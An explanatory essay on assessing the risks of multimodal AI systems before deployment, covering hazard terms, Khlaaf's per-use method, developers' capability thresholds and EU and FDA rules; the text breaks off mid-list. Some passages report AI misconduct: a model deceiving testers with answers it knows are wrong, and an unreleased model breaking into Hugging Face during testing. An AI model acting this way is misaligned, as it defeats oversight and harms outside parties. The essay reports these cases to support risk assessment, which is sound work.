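# Assessing the risks of multimodal AI systems before deployment

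## What a risk assessment of an AI system is

A risk assessment of an AI system is a structured study of the harm the system could do. Assessors ask how harm could come about, how severe and how likely it would be, and what would reduce the risk enough for someone to accept what remains. Engineers have assessed aircraft, weapons and industrial plants this way for decades. AI systems that handle several kinds of data at once are newer and harder to assess, mostly because people can use them for so many things. For example, a model that describes holiday photographs can also describe X-rays, where a mistake matters far more.

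### Models, systems and applications

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound or video. A multimodal model handles more than one modality. Many multimodal models are also general-purpose, which means people can use them in many ways that the maker did not individually specify.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a present-day model as an architecture plus trained parameters, the numbers set by training. A system is the model plus everything else people use with it: the interface, filters, tools and settings. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found that many blurred the boundary between the two. That boundary can determine who is to blame for harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene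 material, and it blamed them rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the material.

Older engineering practice defines a system even more broadly. In the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, a system includes the personnel, facilities and data it needs to perform its function in a stated environment. The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in self-driving mode in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, shows why it matters to include personnel. As Habli and McDermid recount in *AI Safety* (2024), the car's software misclassified Herzberg and her path, but US investigators concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. A study of the software alone would have left out this operator, who was responsible for catching its mistakes.

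An application is a system put to a particular use, for particular users, in a particular setting. The same chat system is one application when a student uses it to draft an essay and another when a pharmacist uses it to check a prescription.

### Hazard, risk, threat, fault and failure

A hypothetical phone assistant lets a shopper photograph a food packet and ask aloud whether the food contains peanuts, and it answers in speech. It processes images, text and sound. The following five words refer to different things about the assistant, though people use them interchangeably in everyday English.

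| Term | Meaning | In the label-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A shopper with a peanut allergy can come away believing that a dangerous food is safe |
| Risk | A hazard rated by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is | The harm could be death; one case in a thousand packets would be a far greater risk than one in ten million |
| Threat | An event, often hostile, that can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Someone prints words on a packet that instruct the model to answer "no peanuts" |
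| Fault | A defect that an error has left in the system | A programmer's code shrinks photographs until small print becomes illegible |
| Failure | The system's inability to do its job within specified limits | The assistant misses the word "peanuts" in a list it should be able to read |

The definitions of threat, fault and failure follow Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf warns that the meanings of fault and failure vary between standards and industries, so an assessor should write down which meanings apply before anyone starts filling in forms.

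A fault can remain in the code for months without causing a failure, because most shoppers hold the phone close enough. Even when the assistant does fail, no harm may follow, because the shopper who asked was only curious. Harm can also occur without any failure. Suppose the specification requires the assistant to read whatever panel is in the photograph, and it correctly reads an ingredients list that doesn't include peanuts. A shopper with a peanut allergy could still be harmed, because the warning about shared machinery is on the other side of the packet.

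### Harm from a system that works

System safety, the branch of engineering from which the method comes, routinely deals with cases like that last one. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way. This definition covers both systems that break and systems that meet their specifications but still hurt someone. It includes the second kind partly because of how software fails. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of its design. Checking that the product matches the design therefore won't reveal that the design was bad.

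Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes. A system requirement states what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it, which in this case is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement limits how the car may do so, by forbidding it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement on every journey and still cause collisions, so it must also meet the safety requirement to be safe for other road users. An engineer can test whether it does.

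People disagree about how much should count as harm. Safety engineers have traditionally meant death, injury and damage to property or the environment. AI also raises concerns about discrimination, misinformation and lost privacy, and Habli and McDermid worry that addressing all of these directly would overwhelm existing safety methods. They favour focusing on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and counting other harms where they contribute to these. This approach is workable for a medical or driving application but fits less well where the main harm is an unfair refusal of a loan. An assessor of such a product will need the broader list.

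### How it differs from neighbouring work

Risk management is an organisation's continuing process for identifying and handling all its risks. A risk assessment is one part of that process, a systematic study of a single system. Khlaaf notes that people often conflate the two. A buyer who does so may accept a supplier's well-documented management process as evidence about the particular product.

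A capability benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains capability as roughly the best a model can perform, but an assessor cares more about how badly it can perform. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) illustrates this with a score of 99.9%, where the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score because a claim of safety has to rule them out. An overall score can also hide whom the failures affect. One of Habli and McDermid's scenarios is a health screening tool that performs at least as well as existing services overall but worse for patients with dark skin.

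Assessors still use benchmarks and similar evaluations. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) first measured what Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, could do and then analysed its hazards. This order would be odd in most industries, where engineers already know roughly what a new pump or valve can do and how it breaks, but nobody knew this about language models. The team then used the measurements to inform their ratings. For example, they rated it improbable that hostile groups would use Codex to build weapons systems, because it could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. That rating applies only to Codex as it was when they tested it, and a stronger model would need a new one.

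Security testing has a different aim. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from a world that is often hostile. Habli and McDermid distinguish them by intent, with safety covering accidental harm and security covering malicious harm. Neither distinction is perfect. For example, an attacker who puts small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision software misread it, which puts road users at risk. Khlaaf addresses this by treating a threat as one type of hazard, so that security testing is part of the wider safety assessment and its findings inform that assessment.

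In cybersecurity, red teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the same term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would prefer to call boundary or stress testing. This probing is useful, but "red-teamed" in a product's documents does not necessarily mean that anyone tested the company's defences.

### Safety and alignment

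In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act on human intentions and values. Heidy Khlaaf's most contentious claim is that AI developers confuse alignment with safety.

A system requirement expresses the intent or needs of the people with a stake in the system, which Khlaaf regards as subjective human values. On this view, a demand that an AI system align with human values is a kind of system requirement. Showing that the system meets it shows that the system does what somebody wanted, but not whether what they wanted will harm anyone or what happens when a well-meant system goes wrong. Khlaaf therefore argues that developers who treat alignment as the safety measure "abdicate" safety, however good their intentions.

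Researchers do conflate the two ideas. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of published research, found 32 papers that define alignment in terms of safety constraints, often a model's reliable refusal of harmful requests. Many of these papers took their standards of harm from existing datasets without systematically checking that the standards suited the people or setting. The label-reading assistant could easily pass a refusal test, because its dangerous answer is polite, on topic and what the shopper asked for.

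Alignment researchers have a reply that agrees with Khlaaf only in part. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish alignment from safety by treating misalignment as only one of four areas of risk. The others are misuse by people, honest mistakes by the AI, and structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. They agree that standard safety engineering, including testing, works well against mistakes. But they argue that misalignment is different because "the AI is an adversary", meaning that it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Their example is an AI that gives confident answers which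 survive human scrutiny, although the AI knows they are wrong. Testers therefore have to consider whether the AI is trying to pass the test, which an engineer testing a brake does not.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini report a related worry that observing behaviour will not give enough assurance as AI systems become more autonomous. They also object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude theoretical work on why advanced systems might pursue harmful goals, even though this work also aims to prevent harm. Khlaaf could accept both points, because one can borrow a method from engineering and still count other work as safety research.

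Some support for Khlaaf comes from people who take misalignment very seriously. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) hold that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because it would serve people with bad aims too. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly concludes that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily make society safe.

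For someone assessing an ordinary product, Khlaaf's argument is stronger. Evidence of alignment should be part of the assessment but cannot replace it. In the earlier Codex study, Khlaaf and colleagues listed alignment as one of several sources of hazards. One example was a programmer who gives Codex buggy code and gets more buggy code back. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to harm humanity as a whole. But smaller mistakes make up most of what can go wrong with a label reader. The alignment researchers' objection is a serious one for highly capable systems that act with little supervision, because good behaviour during a test may not be good evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

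### Where the method comes from

The method began in military engineering. MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in May 2012, sets out how to identify hazards, rate them by severity and probability, and reduce them. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted that approach at OpenAI for Codex in 2022, adding harms such as discrimination and manipulation to the usual injuries and losses. A year later Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, found the Codex analysis unclear about how to cover a model with many different applications. To address this, Khlaaf borrowed the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. An ODD states the conditions under which a system should work properly, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf extended the idea to AI systems in general, with new categories to suit them.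 The paper appeared on arXiv only in June 2026, and the models it names, including GPT-3 and Bard, now look old, but the procedure does not depend on them.

Put together, the steps are these:

1. Choose the application, and settle which parts of the work fall to the model's maker and which to the application's builder.
2. Write down the operating conditions in an ODD.
3. Look for hazards within those conditions, using techniques such as Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which asks how each part or step can fail, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which asks how control of the whole system can become unsafe. Record each hazard in a table, the hazard log.
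4. Test the system for those hazards.
5. Rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, and combine the two in a code called the Hazard Risk Index (HRI).
6. Choose mitigations, which are measures that lower the severity or the likelihood, and write them as safety requirements that someone can test.
7. Check that the mitigations work, and rate each hazard again.
8. Decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains, is acceptable for release, and repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes.

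## Choosing whether to assess the model or each use

The method begins by choosing an application, which assumes that assessors should study one use at a time. Many AI developers begin with the model instead, and test it for a few dangerous abilities regardless of how people will use it. An assessor who uses only one of these approaches will leave some kinds of harm unexamined.

### Why nobody can assess every use

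Khlaaf argues that assessing the safety of a general-purpose multimodal model itself is intractable, because the risks depend on how people use the model and there are too many uses to assess them all.

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally writes a false summary. The mistake hardly matters to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but it could matter a great deal to someone about to sign the contract being summarised, even if the model's error rate is the same in both cases. The paper adds that developers used to train a separate model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. Assessing the model was then practically the same job as assessing its use, but the two became separate once a single model could attempt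 both problems.

Nobody can count the uses exactly, but a rough calculation shows how quickly they multiply. Suppose a model takes in text, images, sound and video. A request can contain any combination of these four, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of inputs, excluding the empty one. If the model produces text, images and sound, the same reasoning gives 7 combinations of outputs. That makes 15 × 7 = 105 input-output routes, such as a photograph plus a spoken question, answered in speech.

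Khlaaf lists 17 example headings for applications, including conservation, law, journalism and human health. Pairing every route with every heading gives 105 × 17 = 1,785 pairs. In general, *m* input modalities, *n* output modalities and *a* headings give (2^m − 1) × (2^n − 1) × a pairs.

| Inputs | Outputs | Routes | Pairs with 17 headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 1 | 17 |
| Text, images | Text | 3 | 51 |
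| Text, images, sound, video | Text, images, sound | 105 | 1,785 |
| The same four and one more | Text, images, sound | 217 | 3,689 |

If one team took four weeks to assess each pair (an illustrative figure), it would need about 137 years for 1,785 pairs. Adding a fifth input modality would more than double that time.

The total is only a rough guide to the work involved. Many of the pairs will never matter. For example, few conservation groups need a model that turns video and sound into pictures. But the headings are very broad. Human health covers both booking a clinic appointment and judging whether a mole looks dangerous, and assessing a model on the first wouldn't show whether it can do the second safely. The count also leaves out differences between users and the many combinations of conditions within a single use.

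Records of what people do with general assistants support Khlaaf's point. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of conversations from OpenAI's consumer product in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations, but a single topic can cover very different uses. Practical guidance includes both tutoring and health advice, so a question about a school essay and a question about a lump can fall under the same topic. Even rare uses involve many messages. By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, so a use that accounts for one message in a thousand would produce 18 million messages a week.

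### The comparison with aircraft

Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model, because even when two applications share a hazard, its source and consequences can differ. Aviation already works this way. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

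An aviation authority can write rules about stalling, fire and evacuation because it knows what an airliner is for. Nobody can write the equivalent rules for a general-purpose model until somebody has named a use. A model maker could object that a model is also a particular design, with a fixed architecture and fixed parameters, but a certificate for it would still be more generic than an airliner's because its requirements would not be tied to a use.

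The comparison with airliners is also weaker because passengers can't change an airliner's purpose, whereas users of a chat system can turn an essay helper into a medical adviser with one question. A per-use assessment therefore protects people only as far as the organisation can keep the system to that use. This is fairly easy for a company that builds one narrow product on someone else's model, but much harder for the maker of an open chat assistant, whose users decide what it is for. Such a maker could assess the most consequential uses and block some others, but it could not truthfully say that it had assessed the assistant for every use.

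### Testing the model for dangerous abilities

Some abilities would be dangerous in almost any product, so developers check for them before considering a specific product. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works. It concerns severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it meets five criteria:

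- Someone can describe a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
- People could not already bring it about, on that scale or at that cost, with tools such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI describes how the harm could occur, sets a High and a Critical threshold, and tests whether a model may have reached either. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

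OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, though testing continued. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. OpenAI confirmed the Critical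 rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later with extra safeguards (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

None of this depended on what customers wanted Astra for. The published test results also came from a version with special access for security work, which is stronger in this area than the version ordinary users get. Testing the stronger version makes sense for finding out how dangerous the model could be, but an assessor of a particular product would test the version its users will have.

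The strongest evidence for testing the model itself comes from an accident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing it. The model had no customers and no approved application, so an assessor working from a list of intended uses would have had nothing to examine. The accident also shows that safeguards tied to a capability threshold will be too weak if the model's capability is rated too low. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

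OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, but it was still using the High and Critical levels in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of that month's new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

Other developers have similar policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic with the first, in September 2023, and counts 11 companies that have followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the 12 companies it compares describe thresholds of dangerous capability. The policies differ in emphasis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, emphasizes written risk reports and outside reviews of them. Google DeepMind added a lower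 tier in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this tier triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

A threshold rating is little help in judging ordinary harm. A label-reading assistant that misses the word "peanuts" could kill a shopper, but a single death falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The assistant's underlying model could be below every threshold and still be unfit to read food packets, or above one and read them very well. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms by other means. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it also placed persuasion outside the framework, to be dealt with through rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A buyer therefore can't use the ratings to find out whether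 a sales assistant will pressure elderly customers.

### Studying people as well as the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI in three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects wider society. A capability test would measure how often the label reader misreads an ingredients list. To study human interaction, researchers would watch shoppers with allergies use it and see whether they check the packet themselves after hearing a confident answer. To study wider effects, researchers might examine whether food companies start to print smaller warnings because they expect everyone to use a phone.

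The idea is good, but developers have mostly worked on the first layer. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found two gaps, both of which matter for multimodal products. Few evaluations covered anything other than text, and most examined the model without the context in which people would use it.

Developers have since broadened their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision, health questions and mental-health conversations with simulated users, alongside the threshold tests. OpenAI also reports how the model behaves while browsing, in workplace software and with users under 18, and its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for products such as ChatGPT Images 2.6. A clinic or a shop can start with these tests, but simulated patients are not the clinic's own patients,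 and the test conditions may not resemble a noisy waiting room.

Layered evaluation doesn't solve the problem of too many uses either. A researcher can test a model's capabilities on their own, but can't study how shoppers respond to an answer without deciding who the shoppers are and what they are asking. Most questions about wider effects also depend on a specific use. The layers are therefore most useful for reminding evaluators what to measure once someone has chosen the application.

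### Identifying the risks of one use

Catalogues of possible risks can run to thousands of entries, with little guidance on which apply to a particular product. To identify the relevant risks, Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM propose a set of questionnaires that different people fill in at different stages, since no one person is likely to know everything about the system.

The team first distinguished six possible sources of risk in a system: the general domain (such as hiring), the specific use (analysing videos of job interviews), its context (who sees the analysis), the training data, the model and the prompt. They then took five risks from IBM's own catalogue, including hallucination (a model inventing false information) and toxic output. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, decided where each risk arises and when someone could first detect it. The panel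 wrote 14 conditions under which a risk might apply, which the team turned into questions.

The paper follows a company that wants a question-answering assistant for a tourist visitor centre:

1. The project owner describes the problem, the users, the people affected and the types of data that will go in. The owner also answers whether people will supply some of the input, whether some users might be malicious outsiders, and whether those outsiders could see the replies.
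2. A data scientist chooses a model and searches its documentation. Did the developer screen the training data for hateful content, find any and remove it?
3. Once the company has settled on both the use and the model, someone checks that the model's terms permit this use.
4. The answers produce a list of potential risks. Visitors type to the assistant and read its replies, and some of them may be malicious, so the list includes prompt injection, in which a user manipulates the model with instructions placed in the input.
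5. Reviewers use the descriptions from the earlier steps to decide which potential risks really matter.

If the model's documentation doesn't mention toxic training data, Piorkowski and colleagues would list toxic output as a potential risk because nobody has ruled it out, though they leave the final rule to each organisation. Listing the risk is the safer default, because otherwise a developer that publishes less would appear to have a safer model.

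Assessing the model separately from its uses also makes the work more manageable. When a company puts the same model to a new use, it has to study the new use and context but can keep what it already knows about the model. This fits Khlaaf's demand for separate assessments, as long as assessors reuse measurements and not ratings. For example, a test of how well a model reads small print is useful for both food packets and medicine bottles, but the harm from a misreading and the chance that someone else catches it differ between the two.

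The IBM paper offers little evidence for its approach. It works through a visitor centre example on paper, with a handful of risks, and doesn't test whether two teams would produce the same list or whether the list would include the risks that later caused trouble. It leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these are hard to tie to particular parts of the system. It also doesn't cover how to set priorities, so a company with ten possible uses would get ten lists and no advice on where to begin. Some laws sort uses by risk, as the EU's AI Act does with education and law enforcement, but legal categories are too broad to rank the uses within one organisation.

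### Choosing which uses to assess first

Suppose a small company builds the label reader on a model as capable as Astra. A good assessment of the product would show that shoppers photograph the wrong side of the packet, but probably not that the model can break into a well-protected browser, because nobody at the company would think to check. Khlaaf could fairly reply that a per-use assessment may include misuse, as the Codex analysis did. But the company is unlikely to have the experts or the access to test for new kinds of cyberattack. It makes more sense for the model's developer to do that testing once and for the company to study how shoppers use the product.

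The company can't study every use at once either. Putting the approaches together suggests this order of work:

1. List the possible uses. Include what the organisation wants, what people already do with similar systems and what the interface would let them do. IBM's questions about users, affected people and inputs are a good form for this.
2. Look up the model's threshold ratings once, for all the uses. If the developer rates it High or Critical in any area, find out whether the matching safeguards apply to the version the organisation will use.
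3. For each use, write down the worst harm that a wrong or misused output could credibly cause.
4. Ask who would notice the mistake before it hurt anyone.
5. Estimate how many people the use would reach, and whether mistakes would fall mainly on one group.
6. Rank the uses by worst harm, then by how easily a mistake would go unnoticed, then by reach.
7. Assess from the top of the list, and keep the other uses switched off until someone has assessed them.

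Likelihood is missing from the ranking because nobody has tested anything yet, and Khlaaf says that estimating the likelihood of AI failures is an open problem even for a full assessment. Reach comes last because popular uses are often fairly harmless.

An invented health service shows the difference this makes. It is considering four uses for a general-purpose model, and all the figures are illustrative.

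| Possible use | Worst credible harm | Who would notice a mistake | People a year | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise callers whether to see a doctor about a skin lesion, from a photo and a spoken description | Death from an untreated cancer | Probably nobody, if the caller stays at home | 20,000 | 1 |
| Rewrite doctors' letters in plain language | Death from a wrong dose | Sometimes the patient or a pharmacist | 150,000 | 2 |
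| Draft a doctor's notes from a recording | Death from an allergy missing from the notes | The doctor, who reads and signs them | 90,000 | 3 |
| Book routine appointments by phone | A delayed appointment | The caller, who receives a confirmation | 400,000 | 4 |

If the service had ranked the uses by reach, it would have assessed the booking line first and the skin advice last. Three of the four uses involve speech, so the service can also save some work by using one set of tests on regional accents to inform all three assessments. A phone line and a consulting room will still need separate checks for noise.

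The ranking depends on guesses, and the guess about the booking line is poor. Some people who ring to book a routine appointment have chest pain, and they could die if the system offers them a slot next Thursday. A receptionist would know this, so the health service should ask one before it settles the order. It could then move the booking line up the list, or keep a person answering the phone until the assessment is done.

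## Dividing the work between model maker and application builder

The health service in the last example would probably build its skin-advice line on a company's general-purpose model rather than train its own. Each organisation would then know things that the other needs. The company knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, but not who will ring the line or what callers will do after hearing the answer. The health service knows its callers but can't look inside the model. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call the developer of a general-purpose model an upstream provider, and a company that puts the model into a product a downstream provider. "Maker" and "builder" are shorter names for these roles.

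### What each side can assess

Application builders face risks from the underlying model beyond its unseen training data. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Hall Render, the model may also influence what a medical product refuses to do, which content rules it follows and which version is running. For example, a model maker might sensibly train its model to reject pictures of naked people. A caller with a changing mole on her breast could then get no advice, and the health service would not find out unless it tested such photographs or the maker told it about the rule.

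| Matter | Who can best assess it | What the other side needs to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Maker | Where the data came from, and which people or conditions it covers poorly |
| Abilities and known failures | Maker | Test results for each modality and for different groups of people |
| Refusals and content rules | Maker | Which inputs the model rejects, and whether the builder can change this |
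| New versions | Maker | Notice before a change, and how long the old version will stay available |
| Users and setting | Builder | Who the users are, what they send in and how noisy or dark it is where they are |
| Harm from a wrong answer | Builder | Which mistakes are dangerous, and who might catch them |
| Failures in use | Builder | The inputs that caused trouble, as far as privacy rules allow |

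Builders have to pass information to the model maker too. If callers from one region keep getting wrong advice because the model mishears them, the maker can't easily fix the problem until someone describes it or sends recordings.

### What the EU requires of model makers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

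Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires makers to give builders enough documentation to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model, its intended tasks, the maker's acceptable-use policy and the kinds of input and output it handles. A health service could receive all of this and still not know how often the model misjudges moles in badly lit photographs.

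Makers of the most capable models have further duties because of systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on them. As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Models below that threshold can also qualify because of their capabilities. Article 55 requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Makers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use.

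A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how makers can do this. Signing is voluntary. A maker that signs commits itself to these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation on a large scale.
2. Analyse each risk, using outside information, tests of the model, scenarios of how the harm could come about, and an estimate of its severity and probability.
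3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria that the maker wrote beforehand, and decide whether to go ahead.
4. Add safety and security measures where the risk is too high, and assess it again.
5. Report the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The steps resemble Khlaaf's method, except that the maker assesses the model without first choosing an application. They also cover more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a further commitment, under which a signatory must decide who in the company owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance.

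None of these steps would help much with the skin-advice line. Like OpenAI's thresholds, they don't cover a harm such as one caller's death from a missed melanoma, so a maker could follow the Code carefully without ever testing its model on images of moles.

### High-risk systems and intended purpose

The Act's rules for complete systems depend on how the system is used. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside check under certain other EU laws, such as the medical-device regulations. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must manage the system's risks and meet several other requirements.

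Much depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider writes in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A health service therefore creates a problem if it describes its product as "a friendly guide to skin care" in one leaflet and "a fast check for worrying moles" in another, because both descriptions count towards the intended purpose.

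The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even when final, but they would make it harder for a company to advertise a use and then disclaim it in its terms.

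These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards became available, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
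|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including fines for those makers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under other EU laws, such as medical devices |

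A provider that releases a system before the relevant high-risk date can keep supplying the same design without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes that design. According to the Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Products built on general models change often, so it will matter a good deal whether a newer underlying model counts as a significant change. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modifications and on how makers and builders divide responsibilities.

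The new ban on sexual images shows that legislators can look beyond intended purpose. It covers systems that a provider intends for making such images, and it also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A company that sells a general image generator therefore has to assess a use it did not intend. The law defines the harm precisely, so the company knows what to test for.

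### When a builder changes the purpose

Suppose a company sells an assistant that sorts and describes holiday photographs, and a chain of clinics offers it to patients for checking moles. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the clinics become the provider if their new purpose makes the system high-risk. They take on all the provider duties, and the photo company stops being the provider of that system.

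The photo company would still have to help. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. But the company doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A builder that starts from a bare model, as the health service would, creates the system itself and so is the provider from the beginning. Article 25 requires it to sign a written agreement with the model's maker on the information, technical access and other help it needs. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, and it's hard to see how a small builder that downloads an open model would get its maker to sign an agreement. These rules belong to the high-risk part of the Act, so builders can't rely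 on them until December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices.

The health service might also fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own photographs. This would rarely make the service a model maker in law. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reports that, under Commission guidance of July 2025, a builder takes on a maker's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Those duties then cover only the change.

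### How the FDA approves a medical use

Medical-device law shows more clearly how approval by use works in practice. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably not regulate a tool that only transcribes a doctor's notes. It could regulate the same tool if the tool started to suggest diagnoses.

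The FDA cleared a product called UpDoc on 23 December 2025. Its maker announced the clearance in June 2026 and, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports, described UpDoc as the first cleared software device in which large language models deal directly with patients. The device helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin:

1. A clinician enters the patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
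2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or speaking. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
3. The software calculates an instruction from the clinician's plan and gives it to the patient.

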